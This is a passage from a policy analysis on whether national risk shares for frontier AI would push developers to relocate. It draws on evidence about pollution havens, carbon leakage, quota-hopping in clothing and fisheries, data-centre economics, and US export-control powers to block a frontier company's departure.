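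Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, re-examined results of this kind for 31 countries between 1990 and 2006. Karlsson's model controls more thoroughly for other factors that affect trade between two countries, and it includes sales within each country. The comparable fall in dirty exports is an estimated 7.5%, which means that rules 10% stricter than the importing country's reduce exports of dirty goods by 1.1%. Of the nine polluting industries Karlsson examined separately, only iron and steel, industrial chemicals and other chemicals showed a robust response. Earlier researchers had classed all three as footloose, meaning able to move fairly easily.

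The result depends somewhat on the model used, since the effect was no longer statistically significant in versions that included domestic sales but did not control for globalisation. It still fits the earlier finding about mobility. High compliance costs may be needed before an industry has any reason to move, but they don't make a heavy plant easier to relocate.

Karlsson also suggests that pollution havens may have become more common. Most of the studies that found none used data from before 1990, when trade was less free. If Karlsson is right, the American estimates from the 1970s and 1980s understate how readily a mobile industry would respond today.

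### Where the firms go

The relocation argument depends on developers moving to particular countries, so it matters where companies go when rules tighten at home. The most careful evidence comes from the US Clean Air Act. Under the 1970 amendments, the federal government decides every year which counties have failed its air quality standards. Polluting plants in those counties face strict rules, while existing plants of the same type in other counties face almost none. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used this difference to compare American multinationals from 1966 to 1999.

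Hanna found that the rules led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. A working-paper version, *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna 2006), explains that these estimates come from data on 2,235 firms and describe the effect of a company going from no regulated plants in an industry to the average proportion, 6%. The total shift was modest, about 0.6% of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. A uniform national rule would probably have a larger effect, because some firms could avoid these rules by moving to another American county.

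Much of the growth seems to have happened at foreign plants the companies already had. Regulated firms were no more likely to start manufacturing abroad, and they did not enter more countries. Large firms accounted for most of the increase. The firms also did not send a greater share of their foreign investment to poorer countries, so the pollution haven effect again appeared without the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

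Newer evidence is less reassuring about poorer countries. Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026), in *Environmental regulation and FDI*, studied 79,696 foreign investment projects between 2003 and 2018. They found no significant effect of environmental rules on investment overall. But in dirty industries, both new plants and company takeovers shifted towards low- and middle-income countries when rich countries tightened their rules. Their measure of strictness comes from a survey of business executives and is much cruder than Hanna's, but their data cover many home countries and a more recent period.

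They also cite *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments* (Chiappini and Gerard, 2025), which found that strict rules deter incoming investment, especially in emerging economies. Firms that invest in poor countries may be there mainly to save money, so extra costs matter more to them than to firms that build in rich countries, which often want the customers there and will accept the rules to get them.

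In clean industries, by contrast, Carril-Caccia and colleagues found that new plants tended to stay in or move to countries with stricter rules. Firms may value a good environmental reputation, or take strict rules as a sign of competent government. An AI developer that sells to banks and hospitals might likewise see some advantage in training its models under a respected regulator.

Battery recycling is the clearest case of a dirty industry moving from a rich country to a poorer one. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) found that lead levels then dropped sharply near the affected American plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recycling plants increased production relative to comparable industries.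 Birth outcomes worsened within two miles of those plants compared with areas slightly farther away.

*Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes battery recycling as well suited to this kind of study, partly because it emits so much lead. The industry is also unusual because its main input, used car batteries, travels easily by lorry, and Mexico already had plants that could take more of them.

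The health findings are a warning that a move can transfer harm to the people of the host country. On their own, they don't establish the equivalent of an oversight factor above 1, which would mean that recycling the same number of batteries did more damage in Mexico than it had in the United States.

### Carbon leakage and the size of the effect

Climate researchers call shifts like these carbon leakage. The European Union's Emissions Trading System is the closest parallel to a risk budget with shares for sale, because it caps emissions and lets companies trade the allowances.

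However, the system is a poor test of what a tight cap would do. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2014) reports that European governments gave companies generous free allowances in the first two phases to compensate for a potential loss of competitiveness. In the third phase, governments justified the allowances as a way to prevent leakage from energy-intensive industries that face foreign competition. Some companies received so much that the compensation became a subsidy. A company that would lose its free allowances by closing a factory has a good reason to keep it open, so low leakage under these conditions would be weak evidence of how a developer that received nothing would behave. Negotiators who wanted to prevent relocation could copy the European approach and give existing developers free shares, but this would leave less for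 states with few developers.

Research on other European rules suggests that some leakage does occur. Karlsson reports that Bagayev and Lochard (2017) found that stricter air pollution rules made EU countries more likely to import dirty goods from Eastern Europe. Bialek and Weichenrieder (2021) studied German multinationals and found that strict rules abroad discouraged them from building new plants in polluting industries but had much less effect on takeovers. Carril-Caccia and colleagues suggest that the reason is grandfathering, which lets existing plants keep operating under older, looser standards. A risk budget with a similar exemption for existing data centres would encourage developers to buy or lease them.

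Leakage and the oversight factor together determine whether a limit makes the world safer. Suppose a state cuts the risk it hosts by C, a fraction L of that risk reappears abroad at its paper value, and the oversight factor is k. The world's risk then falls by

C × (1 − kL)

If 30% of the risk moves (L = 0.3) and the factor k is 2, the world gets 40% of the intended reduction. If all of it moves, any k above 1 makes the world more dangerous. The break-even point is k = 1/L, so a limit that drives away a tenth of the risk does harm overall only if the risk goes somewhere more than ten times as dangerous. L should include only moves that the limit causes, which excludes a data centre that an American company would have built in India anyway.

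Most estimates suggest L is small for ordinary environmental rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that rules had a negligible influence on trade and investment compared with market conditions and the quality of the local workforce. However, their later review, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2017), finds statistically significant short-run harm to trade, employment and plant location, particularly in a limited group of polluting and energy-intensive industries, though it describes these effects as small compared with general trends in production.

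They qualified their 2014 verdict by warning that the impact could grow if countries' efforts to control pollution diverged significantly. Per-capita risk shares would create an extreme divergence between the United States, which would be far over its limit, and India, which would be under its limit.

### How easily frontier AI could move

These studies point to several features that make an industry more or less likely to relocate. The table's ratings for AI are judgements, not measurements, and they assume a territory rule.

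| Feature | Evidence from pollution studies | Frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost as a share of total cost | Karlsson found effects only in dirty industries; Ederington and colleagues found that cost share alone predicts little | Low while there is room, very high once the share runs out |
| Ease of moving the plant | Expensive structures are the strongest reason to stay | Low for a finished data centre, high for one not yet built |
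| Transport cost | High costs discourage moving, but less clearly | Close to zero |
| Need to be near similar firms | No significant effect | Strong for researchers, weak for chips |
| Existing foreign plants | Hanna found no rise in first-time investment abroad | Few in India, Indonesia or Nigeria |

A cement works has to be close to its customers, whereas a developer can send a finished model across the world as a file. Judged by transport alone, frontier AI is more mobile than any industry in the pollution studies.

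It is harder to judge how firmly the plant itself ties a developer to one place. A data centre is a large fixed investment, like a pulp mill, and its owner won't abandon it lightly. But most frontier developers rent their chips, so a developer can leave at the end of a lease while the owner finds another tenant. The industry is also growing much faster than the ones in these studies. If a developer's capacity grew about 4.1-fold a year, like the compute behind the most notable models, more than three-quarters of the capacity it needed next year would not exist yet, and it could choose where to put that new capacity without abandoning anything.

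Researchers are less mobile than chips. They benefit from being near one another, and many have families and homes in California. Ederington and colleagues found that clustering had no significant effect, but this offers little guidance here. They measured clustering by how concentrated an industry was within the United States, and they admit that firms may cluster for other reasons, such as a local natural resource. But under a territory rule that counted only chips, the researchers could stay where they were.

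Hanna's result about existing plants is the strongest evidence here against a quick move to the populous states. If developers behaved like American manufacturers, they would expand first at foreign sites they already knew. For some that might be the Gulf, but the UAE has almost no risk share to offer. India, Indonesia and Nigeria would need many first-time investments, and in Hanna's study that kind of investment showed no response to the Clean Air Act.

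On balance, the computing side of frontier development seems more like the chemical industry than the cement industry, and would probably respond to a cost difference more than the average industry does. A whole laboratory, with its managers and research staff, seems much less mobile.

### Higher costs and outright bans

The comparison is limited mainly because these studies measure how firms respond to higher costs, while a used-up share would forbid the activity. A factory under a pollution rule can usually stay where it is if it pays for better equipment. Even the Clean Air Act's freeze on new plants was a penalty the federal government could impose when a state failed to enforce the law, not the ordinary rule for polluters.

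Estimates based on small cost changes can't be extrapolated to a ban. In the sectors Levinson and Taylor studied, pollution control costs averaged 1.22% of value added and were 11.8% at most. By the highest estimate from Ederington and colleagues, doubling control costs would raise net imports by about a third. A ban doesn't correspond to any percentage increase in cost, and a developer that can't run its next project any other way may accept costs that no chemical company would.

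The relevance of the pollution evidence therefore depends on the alternatives to moving. If states may sell their shares, running out of a share only raises the cost of staying, and the research on costs is a reasonable guide. The same is true if a developer can reduce its project's risk. The American share of 4.2% is too small for a project that needs 5% of the budget, but it would be enough if better security and testing reduced the project's risk by 16%. Safety work would then serve the same purpose as filters in a factory. This works only if regulators can measure the reduction, which they can't yet do with anything like that precision.

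The pollution studies average over hundreds of industries or thousands of firms, so a few large moves hardly affect their results. There are only about 20 frontier projects in the world, so one relocation would shift 5% of the budget. Industries that moved because a quota ran out are a closer precedent, since they also faced a limit on quantity and not just higher costs.

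## Cases in which quotas moved an industry

Quota-hopping means moving or re-registering an activity to use another state's unused quota. The phrase comes from a British dispute of the 1980s over Spanish-owned trawlers, but clothing firms did much the same earlier, and data-centre companies have done it since. A developer that trained in India because the American risk share had run out would be quota-hopping too.

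| Limit | Places with room | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing exports from South Korea, Hong Kong and others | Bangladesh, Sri Lanka | Orders and know-how |
| Spanish access to Atlantic fishing grounds | Britain | The registration of boats |
| Tuna fishing by large fleets in the Pacific | Kiribati | Chinese boats on charter |
| New data centres in Singapore | Johor in Malaysia, Batam in Indonesia | New construction |
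| Advanced AI chips in China | Malaysia, Thailand | Training runs |

### Clothing

From 1974 the Multi-Fibre Arrangement (MFA) let rich countries set quotas on the textiles and clothing they imported from each developing country. A shirt counted against the quota of the country where it was made, whoever owned the factory, so the MFA worked like a territory rule. A Korean company that had used up its Korean quota could have its shirts sewn in another country and still sell them to the same American shop.

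Korean companies had good reason to do this. *The Multi-Fibre Arrangement*, a review essay from Trinity College Dublin, reports that quotas covered 73% of South Korea's textile and clothing exports in 1981 and 97% in 1987, and that exporters used so much of their quota that the limits must have been binding.

Bangladesh exported so little clothing in the late 1970s that it faced no quota. In 1979 the Korean conglomerate Daewoo partnered with Desh, a new Bangladeshi company, which sent 130 recruits to Daewoo's factory in Korea for eight months of training. South Korea had hit its quota around this time, according to a report carried by the San Francisco radio station KALW (2013), so Korean firms had an incentive to produce in countries like Bangladesh.

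By 2004 Bangladesh's clothing industry had grown to export $5 billion worth of clothing a year and earned 76% of the country's foreign exchange income, according to The Moscow Times' *Bangladesh Fears End of Quota*. *Informal Institutions, the RMG Sector, and the Present Challenge of Export Diversification* reports that the country has tried for decades to develop other exports, with limited success.

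*Short and Long-Run Labor Market Effects of Developing Country Exports* (Robertson, Kokas and colleagues, 2020) describes a sharp increase in Bangladesh's garment exports that began when the MFA quotas ended in 2005. This suggests that spare quota was probably not the only reason to make clothes there by then. The year before, The Moscow Times had described an industry of 1.8 million workers that expected disaster. One factory owner with 9,000 employees thought he would have to dismiss six in every ten.

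Other countries did less well. The World Bank found that ending the quotas substantially reallocated production and jobs around the world, which suggests that the quotas had kept many factories where they would not otherwise have been. Its researchers also followed nine developing countries after 2005. The World Bank's *Textile workers in some nations benefitted from quota lift* (2011) explains that exports were not always a good guide to changes in employment.

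The quota seems to have mattered most at the beginning, when it gave Daewoo a reason to train people in a country with almost no garment industry. *Industrial Development Through Tacit Knowledge Seeding* examines how experienced workers from such a foreign-trained pioneer firm pass their know-how to later firms. By 2005 Bangladesh had the skills as well as low wages, and no longer needed the quota. Projects that moved to India because of risk shares might likewise stay there even if governments later gave the United States a larger share.

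### Spanish boats under the British flag

In the late 1970s coastal states claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and Spain's large fleet lost many of its usual grounds. *Why are the Spanish fishing our waters?* (Robinson, Pascoe and Hatcher, 1998) reports that almost 460 Spanish vessels had fished a single ground, Gran Sol, which is now mostly inside Irish limits. Some owners responded by forming British companies and registering their boats in Britain under an 1894 law.

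The first of these boats arrived at the end of 1979, and many more followed between 1980 and 1982. The European Community did not settle its formula for dividing quotas among member states until 1982, so the earliest arrivals came for access to the water, and British quota became a further attraction later. Entry was also cheap, because Britain did not yet restrict licences for the waters they fished and many owners never had to buy one.

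In November 1986 the British government counted 73 Spanish-owned boats fishing against British quotas, 50 of them previously registered in Spain. Five months later a fishermen's federation estimated that there were at least 120 foreign-owned "quota hoppers". That figure may include Dutch-owned boats, so the two counts may not be comparable. By the mid-1990s there were about 150 quota hoppers. They made up 20% of the British fleet of boats over ten metres long and held an estimated 46% of the country's hake quota and 44% of its plaice quota.

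Britain first tried licence conditions. From January 1986, boats had to normally operate from British ports, and at least 75% of each crew had to be British or from other Community countries. For some years, Spaniards did not count toward that 75%. The conditions didn't stop the practice, so the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 required that British citizens living in Britain own at least 75% of each boat, or of the company that owned it. The government took the Spanish-owned boats off the register in 1989, and some spent up to 18 months in port.

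Factortame and other affected companies went to court over 95 boats. In *The Queen v Secretary of State for Transport, ex parte Factortame Ltd* (1991), the European Court of Justice ruled that the nationality and residence requirements broke Community law and that national quotas did not excuse them. But the court allowed Britain to require that a boat be managed and directed from within the country. Earlier, in *Regina v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte Jaderow Ltd* (1989), it had also accepted licence conditions that ensured a real economic link between a boat and the people who depended on fishing. The House of Lords later allowed nearly 100 owners and managers to sue the British government for damages that could exceed $160 million, according to Marine Link's *Spanish Fishermen Given OK To Sue British Government* (1999).

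The years of exclusion also provide some evidence of what would have happened without the quota hoppers. Between 1989 and 1991, according to Robinson and colleagues, local fishermen in south-west England began catching hake, monkfish, megrim and ling. They had shown little interest in these fish before, because British shoppers didn't much like them, but now they started to develop export markets. When the Spanish-owned boats returned, both fleets wanted the quota. Local firms can come to want a share they aren't using yet, and India might find that its own developers want room it has already promised to American ones.

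Britain's lasting answer was the economic link. Under the current English rules, set out in *Economic link guidance* (2024), a boat must land at least 70% of its quota fish in the UK, have UK residents account for at least 70% of crew days, or hand over some quota. It can also combine these:

quota handed over = total landings × (0.7 − share landed in the UK − UK share of crew days) × 0.2

A boat that lands £100,000 of fish abroad with no British crew has to give up quota worth £14,000. Scotland wanted more from this kind of rule, so it raised its own rate from 15% of the gap to 26% in 2023. The quota it received rose only slightly, according to the Scottish Government's *Review of the Amended Economic Link License Condition*.

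An economic link still allows foreign control. While Britain was still in the European Union, Greenpeace found that foreign-controlled businesses held more than two-fifths of England's quota, as reported in EPL's *Greenpeace research shows five largest foreign-owned vessels alone hold 32%*. The rule secures income for the host but does not govern how carefully anyone fishes, so a similar rule for AI could leave the oversight factor unchanged.

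### Tuna boats on charter

A state with unused fishing quota can also charter foreign boats. Under rules adopted by ICCAT (2013), the body that manages Atlantic tuna, a chartered boat can keep its own flag while its catch counts against the chartering state's quota. The flag state must consent, observers must cover at least 10% of the fishing effort, and the boat must normally unload in the chartering state's ports.

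The Pacific rules are looser because the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) exempts small island states, and the boats they charter, from several limits on catches and fishing effort. These states have room because of an exemption rather than an unused quota, but a foreign fleet has much the same incentive to use it. According to a commission paper, some governments treat charters as a step towards a national fleet, while others use them as a long-term arrangement.

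*Sub-contracting on the sea* (Crigler 2018) shows how quickly chartered boats can arrive. In 2013, Kiribati chartered one purse seiner, a boat that catches whole shoals in a large net. In 2014 it chartered ten, nine of them from China. Between those years, the days that Kiribati's purse seiners fished on the high seas rose from 184 to 858. Kiribati's own flagged fleet grew only from 13 boats to 14, so the charters probably explain most of the increase, although no public figures separate the two groups.

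It is less clear that the island states gained much. Nearly 75% of the companies that chartered boats in 2016 were wholly foreign-owned, and most boats probably came with a foreign captain and crew. Crigler also found it unclear who was responsible for a chartered boat on the high seas. The flag state had legal authority over it but little reason to pay attention, because the catch counted against another state. Something similar could happen if an American developer used India's share while most of its staff remained under American law.

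Hawaii's fishermen had used up several of their catch limits for bigeye tuna by late 2015, so regulators let them count up to 1,000 tonnes against Guam's limit, according to AP's *Hawaii-based longline fishermen allowed to keep catching ahi* (2015). NOAA Fisheries' *2022 U.S. Territorial Longline Bigeye Tuna Catch Limits for American Samoa* describes a later agreement for up to 1,500 tonnes. These arrangements let Hawaii's boats keep supplying Hawaii and gave the territories money to develop their own fisheries.

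This supports the idea that a developer able to buy a share has little reason to move, though it is an easy case because Hawaii, Guam and American Samoa are all under the American government. The territories also depended on American negotiators for these payments. Fishermen's News' *WCPFC boosts bigeye tuna catch limit to 6554 metric tons* reports that the negotiators later failed to keep the provision that allowed the transfers, and the payments ended. The chair of the regional fishery council complained that nobody had consulted the territories.

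### Singapore's pause on data centres

Singapore, which would have almost no room under a per-capita risk budget, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much energy. It lifted the pause in 2022 but remained selective about new projects, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) explains. The Edge Singapore reports that the pause capped the country's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

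Much of the new construction went just across the border to Johor, in Malaysia. By February 2024 Johor's total capacity, including planned sites, had passed 1,500 megawatts (MW), according to the market research firm DC Byte (2024), and most of the growth had come in the previous three years. But DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025) put operating capacity at just over 480 MW in mid-2025.

Before the pause, Singapore had been adding about 150 MW a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. At that rate it would have added about 450 MW in the three years to February 2024, a period in which Johor's total grew by at least 750 MW. Demand displaced by the pause could therefore explain at most about 60% of that growth, even if all of it went to Johor. It could explain all of the growth in Johor's operating capacity, which has been less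 than 150 MW a year since 2021.

Neither comparison is conclusive, because demand for AI might have made Singapore grow faster than before. Johor also had other attractions. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) says the pause prompted a rapid migration, but also mentions lower costs, local regulations and the short distance to Singapore. An article in Intelligent Data Centres expected the first wave of demand to come from Chinese cloud companies, which were growing quickly and needed space soon.

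Batam, an Indonesian island, is also close to Singapore, yet DC Byte described the island's market in 2025 as only beginning to gain traction. In Borneo Bulletin's *Byte-sized potential*, the chairman of an Indonesian data-centre association admits that Johor has grown much faster. The pause gave companies a reason to leave Singapore, but it can't explain why so many more of them chose Malaysia than Indonesia. Similarly, risk shares would give Indonesia room for some frontier projects, but developers could still prefer somewhere else.

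The reopening hasn't brought the growth back to Singapore, partly because the country still rations new capacity. In December 2025 it invited bids for at least 200 MW, an increase of 10–15%, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*. Companies asked for far more than Singapore provisionally awarded, and the credit-rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, as BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026) reports.

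### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

In the case closest to frontier AI, American export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy for use at home, so some of them now use chips in other countries. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) describes Chinese companies training AI models in data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), an expert calls this a key route to advanced computing power.

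A Chinese company might rent servers in Malaysia even without the controls, for instance to give customers there faster service. But a training run doesn't need to be near customers, and China has plenty of data centres of its own. Training abroad is therefore better evidence that the controls made a difference than the growth of Chinese cloud services would be.

The company can leave its headquarters and researchers in China, as a developer could under a territory rule that counted only chips. The chip controls differ somewhat from risk shares because they limit the supply of equipment, not the danger of what a company does with it. Still, they show that leading AI developers will train abroad when they can't get enough computing power at home.

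The limit hasn't ended, so nobody knows whether the training would return to China if it did. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the practice as a loophole that Washington is trying to close with a licensing rule issued in November 2026.

### How far the comparison holds

These cases make it plausible that developers would look abroad soon after their home state's share ran out. They don't show how often a quota has this effect, because an industry that hits a limit and doesn't move rarely attracts a court case or a World Bank study. The speed of a move seems to depend on whether the necessary equipment already exists. Kiribati's chartered fleet grew tenfold in a year because the boats already existed, whereas Johor needed several years to build. A developer could move a training run quickly only to a country that already had enough suitable chips.

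Control often stayed with the original owners, as when Spanish companies kept their boats and Chinese developers kept their models. Clothing is the main exception, because Desh was a Bangladeshi company and its workers took their skills to other local firms. Clothing also gave Bangladesh many jobs without any special rule about foreign firms, because sewing takes a lot of workers. However, poor oversight led to disasters such as the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building.

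Data centres are more like trawlers with foreign crews, because they need few local workers once they are running and the owner can send the product abroad at once. A populous state that wanted more than rent and some construction work would have to ask for it, perhaps by requiring the developer to train local researchers or reserve computing time for universities. Britain's experience suggests setting such requirements before the first project arrives. By the time Britain tightened its rules, foreign owners already had boats on the register and were willing to go to court to keep them there.

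India would be less constrained than Britain was. The Spanish owners won because Community law gave them a right to do business in other member states, and an American developer would have no such right in India unless the risk-budget agreement created one.

Frontier AI also differs in having few developers. Factortame and its fellow claimants had 95 boats, several times the number of frontier projects in the world. A government that wanted to stop about 20 projects from leaving could deal with each one individually, which would have been hopeless with thousands of clothing orders. With so few projects, each developer would also have more bargaining power with a host country, which might not get another project if it lost one.

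Equipment is a bigger obstacle. Daewoo could buy sewing machines for Bangladesh without a foreign government's permission, and a Spanish owner already had the boat. Advanced AI chips are scarce, and the United States controls where many of them can go. Governments also regard frontier AI, unlike T-shirts or hake, as a security asset. In the Chinese case, the United States could only restrict the supply of chips, because it had no authority over the developers. If American developers tried to leave, it would have power over both the developers and their chip supply.

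## Whether a spare share would outweigh the other reasons for location

An unused risk share in India could easily be worth more to a developer than the extra cost of building there, but only if states are not allowed to sell their shares. The bigger obstacle is the American government, which could probably stop a frontier company from moving its headquarters abroad, though its current rules do much less to stop one from training models in a foreign data centre.

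### The cost of building in India

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, estimates what the same new data centre would be worth in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The data centre would have a capacity of 100 MW and use Nvidia's GB200 chips.

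For each country, they estimated the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and how soon the site could open. They then projected twelve years of revenue, assuming customers would pay the same everywhere, and added a value for later years. They put the American site's life-cycle value at roughly $10 billion, discounting future income at 6% a year.

Delay reduces this value more than any of the costs they tested.

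| Change to the American site | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| A hot climate, which makes cooling harder | $60 million |

A full site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, so delays are expensive. Construction costs matter less because computing equipment makes up 70–80% of upfront spending and sells for similar prices around the world. India's cheaper labour therefore doesn't make up for its slower projects. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, opened its first 147 MW in thirteen months, whereas the American company Colt started operating a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

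Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the UAE first for profitability, 3.5% ahead of the United States, mainly because a project there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. The ranking does not account for the war with Iran, and a prolonged conflict would drop the UAE to sixth. Finland and Canada ranked behind the United States, and India was fifth. Both the UAE and the United States would be short of room under a per-capita risk budget. The study did not model Indonesia, Nigeria or Singapore.

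### What the share has to be worth

In the rankings, an American site that opened a year late would lose about $550 million in value and fall behind an Indian site built on India's usual timetable. India's disadvantage must therefore be less than about $550 million, and a share worth more than that to the developer would make India the better choice.

The true gap is probably close to this ceiling. In the model, the UAE would still rank ahead of India if the UAE's projects took 18 months longer. If that delay costs as much in the UAE as in the United States, it would turn the UAE's lead of about $350 million into a deficit of about $530 million. India must be at least slightly further behind.

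However, Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that 100 MW is no longer enough for frontier training. The largest AI data centres reached that size in mid-2024, and by March 2026 the largest had reached 1 gigawatt (GW). Most costs grow in proportion to computing capacity, so the researchers expect similar financial results at 1 GW. India's disadvantage would then be up to $5.5 billion.

The timetable may not scale as neatly. Many developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating electricity on site with gas turbines, but this is difficult for the largest data centres. For sites that rely on the grid, the paper's estimates are 39 months in India and 30 in the United States.

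A risk share is a yearly allowance, so the break-even can also be stated as an annual rent. Spread over twelve years at 6% interest, $5.5 billion comes to about $660 million a year. If a 1 GW project needed 5% of the world's risk budget, using India's share would have to be worth about $130 million a year per percentage point.

These figures are rough. The paper reports only moderate-to-low confidence in its timelines for countries other than the United States. It also leaves out India's planned tax holiday for foreign-owned AI data centres, which in an optimistic case would lift India above the United States. A developer might then choose India even without a risk budget.

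The model probably understates a frontier developer's losses from delay, though, because it values computing at the price of renting chips. A developer that opens late may also fall behind its rivals. If the compute behind the leading models keeps growing about fourfold a year, a project that starts nine months late will face rivals with nearly three times as much compute as they had on its planned start date.

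### Shares for sale and shares tied to one place

If states may sell their shares, relocation looks unlikely under the model, because India would have to undercut the market price by more than its cost disadvantage. In the earlier example, five points cost $5 billion, so even if India gave its share away, it would not offset a disadvantage of $5.5 billion.

If developers may use a share only in its holder's territory, an American developer with no room left in the American share has to weigh moving the project to India against dropping it. If it dropped the project, it could still use its home data centre to run finished models for customers, since that uses up no share, but it would lose the next model and perhaps its customers as a result.

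Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that stronger models bring in more customers and revenue and provide better tools for developing the next generation, but they estimate the cost of delay from chip rents alone. They calculate that 5% more revenue would raise a data centre's life-cycle value by about 8.5%. At that rate, 3.2% more revenue would offset India's whole disadvantage. A developer that had to stop improving its models while its competitors carried on would very likely lose more than 3.2% of its revenue.

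The developer could also wait for room in its home country's share. A year's wait costs about as much as building in India, so waiting is worthwhile only if room is likely to open up within a year or so. American projects use many times their country's share, so few developers could count on that. Cost would then be a weak reason to stay, and the developer's main concern would be whether its own government would let the project leave.

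### Whether a frontier company could leave the United States

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could block a frontier company's departure and probably would. In its scenario, a company wants to escape American control, perhaps because of strict federal rules on catastrophic risk. To become fully independent, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property.

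A frontier AI company couldn't relocate in secret. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to take part, and the company would need millions of chips, while smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but it matters little for risk shares, because a developer using India's share under a treaty would have no reason to hide the move.

The government has two sources of legal power that don't require a new vote in Congress. The Export Administration Regulations cover AI chips, and taking a chip out of the country counts as an export even if its owner stays the same. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving foreign interests in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Courts have limited how presidents can use such powers, most recently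 in a ruling against President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood Research considers that case different because tariffs are taxes rather than outright restrictions.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce relaxed the controls after about two weeks, and Anthropic restored access (Fortune, 2026).

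This is strong evidence that the government will act quickly against a frontier developer, but weaker evidence that it has the legal authority to do so. Rozenshtein calls that authority plausible and thinks it fits model weights best. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreign user's question counts as an export, because the user never receives the model itself. It also notes that IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", an argument one company has used in a lawsuit against the order.

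None of these objections would help a developer that wanted to ship chips to India, because chips are physical goods and plainly fall under export law. It is less clear that export law covers model weights, because the government has since removed the only entry on its control list that named them. Redwood's claim that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal therefore seems too strong for weights, unless Commerce restricted them by letter, as it did with Anthropic's models.

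Redwood Research thinks a company that tried to abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Most of the chips it uses are probably in the United States, and the US government could press chip manufacturers not to supply it with new ones by threatening their access to American equipment and software. International banks that want to do business in the United States would also have to refuse to serve it. Employees could leave with what they remember, but Redwood doubts that this would be enough to compete.

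The location of today's chips will matter less over time, because most of the chips a fast-growing developer will need in two years do not exist yet. Control over new chips matters more, and the United States is in a very strong position to exercise it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the government has kept the worldwide reach of a rule that applies American export law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A developer also has few alternatives. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports one analyst's view that no other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

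Political will to block a departure is more debatable. Redwood Research expects the White House, Congress and most of the public to support blocking one, and cites the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats AI dominance as a national security imperative. Yet the government has been willing to give up some of its advantage for trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption against licensing sales of certain chips to China and replaced it with case-by-case review.

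Redwood replies that chip sales earn money for American companies, while a company's departure would benefit the country little. The government can also stop the sales later, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left. Congress has moved towards tighter controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that three export-control bills with substantial bipartisan support had made it into the Senate's package for the annual defence bill. But their supporters mainly want to keep chips and chipmaking tools away from China, so the bills are weak evidence of how Congress would react to an American project in India.

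Redwood Research thinks the US government would also block moves to friendly countries, and notes that Washington has threatened allies before to make them enforce chip restrictions against China. This argument is convincing for a whole company that wants to escape American control, but much less so for a developer that keeps its headquarters, staff and bank accounts in California and rents chips in India from an American cloud company. Washington would keep most of its leverage over that developer. Redwood expects a substantial backlash even to a gradual move of employees and data centres, but current American chip policy is fairly permissive toward American companies that compute abroad.

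### The chip rule of November 2026

The newest part of that policy took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals mainly with Chinese developers that rent chips in other countries. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster, or roughly 760 high-end chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

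The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. But companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements.

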